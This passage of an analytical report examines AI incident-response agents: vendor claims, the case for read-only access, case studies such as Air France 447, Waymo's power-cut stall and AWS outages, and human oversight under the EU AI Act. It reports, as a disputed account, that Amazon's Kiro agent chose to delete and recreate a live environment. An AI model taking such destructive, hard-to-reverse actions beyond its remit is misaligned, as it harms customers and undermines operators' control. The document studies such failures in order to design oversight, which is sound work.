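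Microsoft also sells a more general product, Azure SRE Agent, and uses it internally. *Run Modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post messages without approval unless the customer adds other controls.

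According to an earlier version of Microsoft's *Run modes* page, new incident response plans started in Review mode by default. In the later version, they start in Autonomous mode, although Microsoft still recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts. Customers who accept the default therefore do not get the mode Microsoft recommends for those cases.

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then set it to Autonomous for the types of incident where they always approve. That may be too short to judge the agent reliably. If it makes ten proposals in that period and all are right, its true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The shop engineers' restart would also have passed this test, since it had worked all four times before Friday.

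Microsoft's claims about results have changed quickly. They come from vyomnagrani (2025), in *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent*, from Microsoft's announcement of the general release, from AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, and from Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026):

| Date | Incidents | Engineers' time saved |
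|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | No figure | Over 20,000 hours in total |
| March 2026 | Over 35,000 mitigated | Over 20,000 hours a month |
| April 2026 | Over 35,000 handled autonomously in nine months | Over 50,000 hours in nine months |
| August 2026 | Over 1.5 million processed, "up to 50%" resolved without people | No figure |

The March and April figures are consistent only if about two fifths of the savings over nine months came from a single month, which is possible if use grew very fast. Half of August's 1.5 million incidents would be 750,000, about 21 times the April figure, so the August count may include events that the earlier counts left out. Genkin writes that Microsoft handles over a hundred thousand service alerts a month and that most are early warnings. If many of the 1.5 million were such warnings, resolving half of them would be less impressive than it sounds.

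AbdulAziz also reports that one product team, Azure App Service, cut its time to mitigate from an average of 40.5 hours to 3 minutes. Faster investigation probably doesn't explain all of this roughly 800-fold drop. A few incidents that stay open for weeks can dominate an average, and the agent may be handling a different mix of incidents.

### What vendors and their customers report

Companies that sell incident agents mostly publish their successes. Rachleff and colleagues report that at AngelList, an investment platform, Cognition's agent handled half of all incidents from start to finish and found the root cause 3.5 times as often as the company's own tool. At the software company Reducto, the agent noticed a worrying trend across several alerts and opened an incident well before the main alarms fired. This early detection is encouraging because it did not depend on anyone setting the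 right alert threshold in advance. The agent also often repairs Reducto's medium-severity problems before paging anyone.

Some comparisons rest on a single incident. In Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses*, the company's assistant found a faulty database query in 8 minutes, while the on-call engineer took 28. The incident shows that the assistant can be faster, but a company can choose which incident to write about.

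NeuBird goes further than most and makes its agent the incident commander, which coordinates the response and brings people in when it needs their judgment. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports this from an interview with the company's president at a trade event. This arrangement reverses the usual hierarchy, so it depends more than the other systems do on the agent recognising its own limits.

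There seems to be no independent survey of on-call engineers to check these claims against. PagerDuty reports that 81 percent of the executives it surveyed trust agents to act for their organisation in a crisis such as an outage, but executives are not usually on call. The closest alternative is *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), which asked developers at one company which tasks they would not want AI to handle, and why. It received 1,193 responses, only 14.9 percent of those invited, and its questions covered daily software work in general.

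### The case for read-only access

Beth Adele Long and John Allspaw of Adaptive Capacity Labs, who specialise in how people respond to incidents, are more cautious than the vendors. *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026) contains their answers to engineers' questions. Long recommends that agents have read-only access during incidents. She considered an exception for trivial cases but rejected it, because any write access powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. She argues that incidents are confusing enough without engineers having to undo a strange decision that an agent carried out at high speed.

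Reading an agent's conclusions also takes time. Allspaw said that people have to second-guess their colleagues too, but how much depends on their experience with the colleague and how that person reached the conclusion. Long added that engineers know whose short remark to trust, while an agent tends to produce a "wall of text" and sound certain even when it is wrong.

The time lost to wrong diagnoses can cancel out the time saved by correct ones. If a wrong diagnosis wastes 20 minutes, as CoreSec's operators reported, and a correct one saves ten, an agent has to be right more than two thirds of the time to save time overall. It may easily exceed that rate on familiar incidents but fall well short on new ones. An agent that posts a few checkable facts with links to the data, as Google's alert tool does, should waste less of engineers' time when it is wrong.

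The main objection to read-only access is that somebody has to wake up for every recurring incident while customers wait. Google tries to avoid this with a gateway that gives agents only tools that cannot take down the service by themselves. This is a reasonable answer to Long's concern, but Google has not published how often its agents' actions have done harm. For a company without such a gateway, her advice seems right, at least at first. Much of the benefit at Kiro comes from reading data, and Anthropic's kit for setting up an on-call agent is read-only.

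### What sets the boundary in practice

Most of these systems do not use novelty as the direct test for who acts:

| System | What it does without asking | What a person decides | Main basis of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Mitigates minor incidents | Critical operations and requests that the gateway downgrades | Severity and risk of the action |
| Kiro's triage agent | Reads data and posts a diagnosis | What to do next | Permission |
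| CoreSec | Diagnoses network faults when the evidence is clear | Cases with missing or conflicting evidence | Quality of evidence |
| Azure SRE Agent | Changes that the customer has set to Autonomous | Other changes to Azure infrastructure | Permission for each type of incident |
| Anthropic's first responder | Investigates and drafts fixes | Whether to merge them | Permission |
| PagerDuty's tiers | Repairs incidents with known fixes | Incidents that are new or partly understood | Novelty |

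Novelty still matters indirectly, because Google limits L3 to well-defined scenarios and Microsoft suggests autonomy for familiar patterns. In both cases people decide in advance which incidents count as familiar, but software has to match each live incident to one of those types, and it can make the same mistake as the shop's agent.

Severity is easier to measure than novelty, but it can change quickly. The shop's alert fired when 2 percent of checkouts were failing, and a few minutes later one in six was failing. An agent allowed to handle minor incidents should therefore recheck the severity before each action.

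Reversibility is a better basis, because it limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis whether or not the incident is new. Engineers can also assess it for each action beforehand, although they can misjudge it, as with the shop's restart. Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, takes a related view in DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026). He would let an agent ship its own fixes in a test environment, where mistakes do little harm, but wants a person to approve them in production.

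Permission is the easiest boundary to enforce, since an agent with read-only credentials cannot restart anything. Letting an agent act after approval is a weaker safeguard, because the reviewer can approve a bad fix. The shop's agent had to ask, and the engineer agreed within about a minute. OneUptime's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and do not review every line their agents write, so an engineer who gets a proposed fix at three in the morning may be looking at unfamiliar code. Darin Pope, a host of the podcast, describes an agent that stops a crash by adding a check for a missing value without finding out why the value was missing, and a tired engineer could easily approve that fix.

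### What averages hide about new incidents

As with the nurses' scores, an average improvement in repair times can hide slower repairs on new incidents. Suppose a company has 90 familiar incidents that take 30 minutes each and 10 new ones that take 120 minutes each, for an average of 39 minutes. An agent then cuts the familiar incidents to 24 minutes but misleads engineers on the new ones, which now take 135 minutes. The average falls by 10 percent, to 35.1 minutes, even though each new incident takes 15 minutes longer. Nothing suggests that this happened in Google's test, but a 10 percent average improvement alone could not rule it out.

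Percentages of incidents resolved have a similar problem. If an agent handles half of a company's incidents from start to finish, the unprecedented ones are probably mostly in the other half. The percentage doesn't show whether the agent's work helped the engineers with those incidents or left them with extra damage to repair. Some incidents counted as resolved may also have recurred.

Operators could answer most of these questions from records they already have. They could report incidents with a new cause or combination of causes separately, and give the time from handover to mitigation, how many incidents reopened within a day, and how many agent actions engineers had to undo. Because such incidents are rare, a single company's figures would be uncertain for months, and the worst cases might still be too rare to appear.

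## Case reports of unusual incidents in automated systems

Some incidents are too rare to show up in a company's figures but are reported in enough detail to follow a handover minute by minute. The five cases below come from aviation, driverless cars and cloud computing. Independent agencies investigated the two flights. The other three accounts come mainly from the operators and, in one case, from journalists whose account the operator contradicts.

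### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders. France's air-accident investigators, the BEA, then reconstructed the flight almost second by second in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain had gone to rest at about 2:02, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control soon followed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed, so the aircraft's computers were receiving speeds that disagreed. The computers also dropped the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. A check designed to detect blocked probes worked, but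 the cockpit display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and not the inconsistent speeds.

The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague correctly said "we've lost the speeds", but neither of them called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. By about 2:10:36 the left-hand display showed the correct speed again. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started. It sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The crew's response turned a fault that was already clearing into a much worse problem.

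When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute and he had less than three minutes left. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and tried everything. To diagnose the problem, he needed to ask them what had happened and in what order, but the BEA concludes that the urgency prevented this. An engineer paged by an agent after several failed repairs could be in a similar position.

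By then the stall warning had also become misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, which silenced the warning. Lowering the nose was correct but could bring the warning back, and raising the nose could stop it. At least twice, the co-pilot seems to have responded to the returning warning by pulling up. An incident agent that treats a cleared alert as proof of recovery could make the same mistake if its repair cut off the telemetry behind the alert.

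All three pilots had practised for the fault, unreliable airspeed, in a simulator during the previous training season. But that exercise did not include the many messages they saw on the night, and neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Like the 747 pilots in Casner's experiment, they had practised for the emergency but met it in an unfamiliar form. A simulation of the first 50 seconds suggests that if the co-pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but hardly changed altitude.

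### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 was climbing out of Singapore, bound for Sydney, when its crew heard two loud bangs almost together. A crack in an oil pipe had started a fire inside engine 2. A turbine disc then came off its shaft, spun too fast and burst through the engine casing (Australian Aviation, *ATSB finds fatigue crack on engine pipe cause of QF32 incident*, 2013). According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), debris significantly damaged the aircraft's structure and systems. The crew completed the required actions for a "multitude of system failures" and landed safely back in Singapore.

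Nobody could have written a checklist for the exact damage to QF32. If 20 systems can each either work or fail, there are more than a million possible combinations. But the crew had required actions for the separate failures, so they did not have to invent a response to all of them at once. The investigators' preliminary report highlights the crew's thorough and systematic approach, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* (2010).

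They were also in a better position than the Air France co-pilots. Soon after the bangs, their instruments indicated that engine 2 had failed, so they knew roughly where the trouble had started. Centre for Aviation's *ATSB* reports that they had five flight crew on board. The Air France cockpit had only two people in it for the first minute and a half. Most importantly, the aircraft stayed flyable long enough for the crew to work methodically.

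The crew landed without knowing about the cracked pipe, which investigators found later. Like a mitigation, their approach worked even though they didn't know the cause, but it depended on having time. If the damage had been worse, the same careful work might have taken too long.

### Waymo's vehicles in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car occasionally sends a remote helper a request to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the traffic jams. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos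 Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's vehicles had encountered dark traffic signals before, but never so many at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

A queue like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose 20 helpers each need half a minute per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, requests wait very little. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes behind 200 others. Waymo has not published its real numbers, but a deferral rule that works well for a small fleet can fail this way when the fleet grows.

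The helpers may also have had a poor view of the street. According to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, they work from live and recorded camera images and a 3D map of what the car's sensors detect, and bandwidth for these may be scarce in a large power cut. A power cut that causes handovers can therefore also limit what the helpers see when they receive them.

As the power cut went on and city officials urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. In doing so, Waymo handled thousands of separate questions as a single incident. An earlier pause would probably have prevented some of the congestion, but it would also have left passengers without rides while many cars could still operate.

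Waymo is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The cost rule supports this when the queue is long, but the change is safe only if the cars are usually right when they cross without requesting help. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they are. This evidence would be stronger if Waymo had published how many of these crossings involved a helper and how many cars got stuck.

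### The AWS outage of October 2025

At AWS, the automation reached a state it could not repair. As described earlier, a slow copy of an address-updating program put back an outdated plan, which another copy then deleted. The slow copy had checked only once, before it started work, that its plan was the newest, and the result was out of date by the time it applied the plan.

The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked all later updates. AWS runs the program independently in three locations so that the others can continue if one fails. This did not help, because none of the copies could apply a new plan. Engineers had to correct the problem by hand, and then deal with its consequences:

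| Time, 19–20 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database service lost its address |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identified the address records as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes had repaired important internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers had restored the address, and the system that manages servers began to re-register them |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limited incoming work to that system and began restarting parts of it |
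| 5:28 a.m. | All servers were registered again, but network updates had piled up |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detected repeated failures in the health checks for load balancers, which distribute traffic |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off the automatic response to those checks |
| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ended |

The engineers needed 50 minutes to find the faulty records and restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage's total length. For most of the remaining time, systems were recovering from the original fault and overloading one another.

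The engineers had no recovery procedure for the overloaded server-management system, so they took care not to make things worse. An agent with a playbook for restarting the system would have had only half of the solution, because the restarted parts would probably have become overloaded again without the limit on incoming work.

Later that morning, automation made the shortage of capacity worse. Health checks were testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so working equipment alternately failed and passed, and the automation kept removing it from service and putting it back. The growing load then delayed the checks, which caused the automation to take even more capacity out of service. Engineers solved the problem by switching off the automatic removals, and turned them back on once the servers had recovered.

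AWS built its customer-support site to bypass the account-information system if that system did not respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. An agent's rule for deferring to people can also fail when data is wrong, because a wrong measurement is harder to detect than a missing one.

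Afterwards, AWS disabled the address-updating automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit is useful against new failures because it works even if nobody recognises them.

### The Kiro interruption and the search for a case from 2026

An AI agent was involved in a smaller AWS interruption that December. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system used by customers. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

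Amazon disputes this account and attributes the interruption to user error in configuring access controls. It describes the event as brief but gives no duration. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

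The accounts of the cause are less contradictory than they seem. Kiro normally asks for authorization before it acts, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, and The Decoder adds that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why an agent would choose it. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same, but to compare the risks, it would have to show how often people and agents with such access choose to delete a live system.

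Neither side has said what Kiro was trying to fix, when engineers noticed the damage or what they knew at that point, so it is unclear whether a better handover would have shortened the interruption, or even whether Kiro was responding to an incident. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the underlying problem was unprecedented. The case does show how much damage a single action can do when it is hard to reverse. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems, which adds a second person's judgment before damage occurs.

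There seems to be no public record of a 2026 outage that an incident-response agent made worse. In August, Hochstein still described such an incident as a future event. The closest reports concern AI that writes software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers research suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI-written code. The research is relevant to how many incidents there will be, but it doesn't show how well agents respond to them.

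The Financial Times also reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that Amazon engineers had more urgent incidents to deal with each day. The engineers blamed job cuts, so it would be a mistake to attribute the increase to AI.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that agents rarely make incidents worse. Most of the agents described earlier can change little or nothing without approval, so they have had few chances to cause further harm. Smaller mistakes are also easy to miss, and few of CoreSec's wrong repairs seem to have reached a post-incident review. If an agent's failed repair adds 20 minutes to an already serious outage, the company may publish only the original cause.

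### What made the difference

The table compares what people faced in each case with what decided the outcome:

| Case | What was new | What people had to work with | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | A known fault at high altitude, with many messages | 46 seconds before the lasting stall warning, and no message naming the fault | The co-pilot kept pulling the nose up |
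| Qantas 32 | The combination of failures | A flyable aircraft and a large crew | Methodical work on each failure |
| Waymo | Thousands of dark signals at once | A growing queue of requests | Delayed answers, then a pause in service |
| AWS, October | An unlikely sequence of updates, then a chain of overloads | No procedure for the first overload | Repairs by hand, limits on work and switching off automation |
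| AWS, December | Possibly nothing except the agent's involvement | Not published | Wide permissions and an action that was hard to reverse |

How badly these incidents ended seems to have depended more on the time available to respond than on how new the incident was. The Air France crew had a procedure for their fault, yet their flight ended worse than the Qantas flight, where no single checklist covered the combination of failures but the crew could keep flying while they worked. The AWS engineers could try several mitigations over many hours because, although customers were seriously affected, no one's life depended on the next minute.

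A better test for novelty would not have helped much either. The A330's autopilot disconnected as soon as its speed data became unreliable, and Waymo's cars asked for help as designed. Both systems handed over promptly, but the pilots had too little information and the people responding to Waymo's cars had too many requests. At AWS, the automation did not detect that it needed help, but customers' connections failed at once and engineers started work immediately.

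In three of the cases, people also needed to stop automation that was still running. AWS's engineers switched off the response to health checks, and Waymo parked its cars. On the A330, the flight director bars, which show pilots how to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. For part of the flight the bars indicated a climb, and the BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is to switch the flight director off. An engineer taking over from an agent may similarly need to hide its recommendations as well as stop its actions.

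### Why these cases give no rates

Failures are much more likely than successes to produce a detailed public report. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an incident affects customers broadly and significantly, so it published one for the October outage but not for the Kiro interruption. Successes usually become public when a company wants to describe its product. Somarouthu, for example, used the night alarm to explain how the Kiro team's triage agent works.

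The Air France investigation is unusual because the BEA also looked for earlier flights that had ended well. It studied 13 cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and every crew kept control. In one case the displayed speed stayed wrong for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, more than three times as long as on any of flight 447's displays.

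Judging by these flights, the co-pilots' response to the stall warning probably mattered most in the crash, more than their failure to use the procedure. The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 other crews had used the procedure either, and four of those crews did not identify the problem correctly. Sharp nose-up commands were not always fatal either. On a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled up after their probes iced over, but they responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down, and the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

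Hindsight also makes the decisions before the accident look worse than they may have seemed at the time. Air France had started replacing the probes with a newer model, and the first aircraft got them on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. The European regulator had examined earlier cases of icing and decided not to make the replacement compulsory. The aircraft in those cases had not strayed far from their flight paths, and the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators believed that the existing procedure covered the risk and had not noticed that crews weren't using it.

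Even these 14 flights do not give a reliable accident rate. One crash in 14 would be 7 percent, but the BEA could study only flights with enough data, and it left out several other known cases. Crews had also often reported such events too vaguely for investigators to follow up. The five cases in this section are an even worse basis for a rate, because each was chosen to illustrate a particular kind of problem.

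An organisation that wants to know how often its handovers go wrong would also have to examine those that end well. It could pick 20 at random every quarter and record what the agent had done, what the engineer knew on taking over and how long it took to find the problem. The sample would still miss the rarest incidents, but it could reveal a procedure that nobody follows before it contributes to a serious failure.

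## Who owns an unprecedented incident and answers for its outcome

Under the common rule, a person owns every new incident, has authority over it and must answer for its outcome. An organisation can meet this rule by putting a name on a rota, but that person's ability to do the job depends on arrangements made long before the alert fires.

### What an owner needs

The incident's owner needs the authority to stop the agent altogether. An engineer who can reject one restart but can't keep the agent from trying something else a minute later does not control the incident.

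The owner needs the telemetry and a record of everything the agent has done, in addition to the agent's own summary. The agent must not be able to alter that record. In May 2026 guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies recommended denying agents write access to logs and blocking any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

The owner needs enough time to check a diagnosis, which takes longer than reading it. Competence is harder to define, because nobody has experience of an unprecedented incident. It probably means knowing how the system normally behaves, being able to investigate, and knowing whom to call when that isn't enough.

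The owner's work continues after the service recovers, because somebody still has to find the cause, tell the people affected, arrange a remedy and correct what the agent learned. At the online shop, the remedy was forty refunds.

*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for people who review AI output in health care. According to the paper, a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not by itself demonstrate effective oversight. The list also includes independence, which is easy to overlook. For example, an engineer whose manager complains about slow approvals is not very free to withhold approval.

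### A fix at three in the morning

Suppose the shop's failure had happened at 3 a.m., with a newer engineer on call who hadn't handled any of the four earlier outages. The engineer's phone shows a short report that the payment service has run out of database connections, that the same thing has happened four times before, and that the runbook recommends a restart. Below the report are buttons to approve or reject the restart.

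The engineer would see that the restart is a bad idea only after finding out that there has been no faulty release, that the payment provider is slow, and that a restart cuts off payments halfway through. None of this is in the report. Rejecting the restart leaves one checkout in six failing, and the engineer has nothing better to propose, so almost anyone would approve it.

This engineer is an owner in name only, and the approval does little for customers either. Let r be the chance that the engineer catches a wrong fix. The chance that the agent proposes a wrong fix and the engineer lets it through is

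(1 − p)(1 − r).

If an AI agent has a 50 percent chance of proposing a wrong fix for a new fault and no one reviews it, the chance of applying a wrong fix is also 50 percent. If an engineer reviews the fixes and catches one wrong fix in ten, that chance falls only to 45 percent. If the engineer catches six in ten, it falls to 20 percent. A company that has never measured what share of wrong fixes its engineers catch does not know whether its approval step protects anyone.

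Some fairly easy changes would help. The report could list what the agent has not checked and what the restart would interrupt. A third button could pause the agent and ask customers to pay later, which would lose some sales but avoid charging anyone twice. The engineer could also have standing permission to take ten minutes and wake a colleague. If the company can't make any of these changes, it would be more honest to let the agent restart the service by itself and record that the company chose this.

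### The responsibility gap

Even a well-equipped owner may face an outcome that nobody could have foreseen. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines make this a general problem. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they are able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine are in principle unable to predict its behaviour.
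3. So they cannot be morally responsible or liable for what it does.
4. Society will not realistically give up such machines, so it faces harms that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot assign to anyone.

An unprecedented incident looks like a strong case for this argument, because both the failure and the agent's response to it may be new.

The first step seems too strict, though. People answer for risks they knowingly take, even when they can't predict how the harm will happen. The owner of a dog that bites doesn't know whom it will bite next. Similarly, a company that lets an agent restart services at night can't predict which restart will do damage, but it knows that some probably will.

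Matthias's claim that operators have lost control is too broad for incident agents. Nobody can reliably predict what an agent will conclude about a new failure, but operators can predict that an agent with read-only credentials won't restart anything. They regain some control by limiting what the agent can do.

Answerability covers more than blame. The shop owes forty refunds even if everyone there acted reasonably, and the law often makes companies liable for defective products without proof of fault. Matthias may be right that sometimes nobody deserves blame, since knowing that something will go wrong eventually is plausibly a weak basis for blaming anybody for a particular disaster. But that doesn't mean nobody can explain the outcome and bear its costs.

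In practice, the bigger problem may be that nobody can find out what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to ascribe as systems of people and machines become more complex. The Australian Signals Directorate describes several agents that plan, retrieve information and act, and together wrongly approve a payment. Each agent made only part of the decision, and the fragmented logs hide which part was wrong. Somebody may well have been at fault in such a case. Better logs would help identify who, but would do nothing about the gap that Matthias describes.

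### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has nearly the opposite worry, that somebody will be blamed and it will often be the wrong person. In a 2019 article she called that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

She argues that when automation takes over most of the control of a system but leaves a person formally in charge, that person has to deal with its failures, often with little information. Afterwards, it is easier to see what the person did in the last few minutes than what a designer decided years earlier, and the company that built the system has little reason to correct the impression that the person was at fault. The person therefore takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology and its makers.

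One of Elish's main examples is Air France 447. The investigation partly supports her, because no message identified the fault and the stall warning stopped when the aircraft was in great danger. But all 13 crews in the similar cases the investigators studied kept control, so the pilots' actions also mattered. A person with limited control can deserve some of the blame without deserving all of it.

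A few striking cases also can't show how often blame goes to the wrong person. Amazon's attribution of the Kiro interruption to user error could be an example of a crumple zone, or it could be correct.

In a 2020 study of how outsiders assign blame, Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal accidents in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants put more of the blame on whichever had made it. When both had, participants blamed the machine less. An engineer who approves an agent's wrong fix shares in the mistake, so the result suggests that the engineer would get more than a fair share of the blame. The accidents were hypothetical, however, and colleagues who know the system may judge differently.

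An experiment that Kevin Tobia and colleagues published in 2021, with about 2,000 American adults, suggests why an engineer might approve a fix despite having doubts. Participants judged doctors whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, they judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. The restart in the shop's runbook was the equivalent of standard care, so an engineer who refused it and made things worse would probably have faced more pressure to justify the decision than one who approved it, even if refusing was the better decision.

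Blameless reviews reduce this pressure within a company, but they don't bind its customers, regulators or courts.

### When human control is meaningful

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for whether people really control an autonomous system. They drew on a debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people wanted to require "meaningful human control" but did not agree on what it meant. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every decision but controls very little, so the two philosophers looked for a definition that does not depend on having a person involved each time.

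On their account, control is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If both conditions hold, people can have meaningful control even when nobody approves each action, but an approval button does not make up for the failure of either condition.

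On Friday the shop's agent failed the tracking condition because its proposed restart didn't take into account the shop's good reason not to charge customers twice. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example, in which an agent with the goal of maximising uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. Whether the shop met the tracing condition depends on whether anyone there understood that the agent might match a new failure to an old one. Whoever installed the agent had much longer to think about this than the engineer, who had about a minute.

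The tracking condition is hard to apply to unprecedented incidents because nobody can confirm in advance that an agent will respond to the relevant facts without knowing what those facts will be. People's reasons also conflict. The shop's sales manager may want checkouts back immediately, while its accountant would rather wait than refund double payments. The theory does not settle whose reasons should take priority, so the shop would have to rank them itself.

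Even so, a team could test part of it by staging failures in which the quickest repair does hidden damage, such as charging customers twice, and counting how often the agent avoids that repair.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has detailed legal requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

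- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies and "unexpected performance"
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the organisation that uses the system its own duties. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also suspend the system if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present certain risks, report serious incidents, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

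These duties cover most of what an owner needs. Neither article mentions the time an overseer needs to reach a decision, although "support" could be read to include it. Six months is also a short time to keep logs of rare incidents. If the cooling in the shop's server room fails once every three years, the logs from one failure could be deleted long before the next.

The requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

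Many incident agents will never count as high-risk. Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under EU amendments that took effect in July 2026, AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as service efficiency, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. These rules almost certainly don't cover the shop's agent, but they probably cover an agent that can shut down a waterworks' pumps. It is harder to tell whether they cover an agent at a cloud provider that serves hospitals.

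Lawyers have also criticised how the Act deals with over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. A better report and more time would probably help the engineer at 3 a.m. more than knowing about automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to check whether oversight meets the Act's requirements. One way would be to run drills in which some of the agent's reports are wrong.

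The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners comes closest to a rule for new incidents. It recommends that agents stop by default and escalate to a person in "uncertain scenarios". But an agent can follow this only if it recognises that it is uncertain, and the guidance warns that language models do not usually learn to identify questions beyond their knowledge. Another of its recommendations protects the system even when the agent is confidently wrong. System designers or operators, and never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, based on each action's likely impact and whether anyone can reverse it.

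*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and Australian Signals Directorate, December 2025) is voluntary guidance for industrial plants, written by the same six agencies and three others. It is stricter than the guidance on agents. It holds that people are ultimately responsible for physical safety and that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. It says operators should set thresholds for returning to control without AI, limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and train staff to check AI output against other sources, including their own senses. The agencies add that taking part in decisions keeps people in practice for emergencies, which is Bainbridge's point about plant operators.

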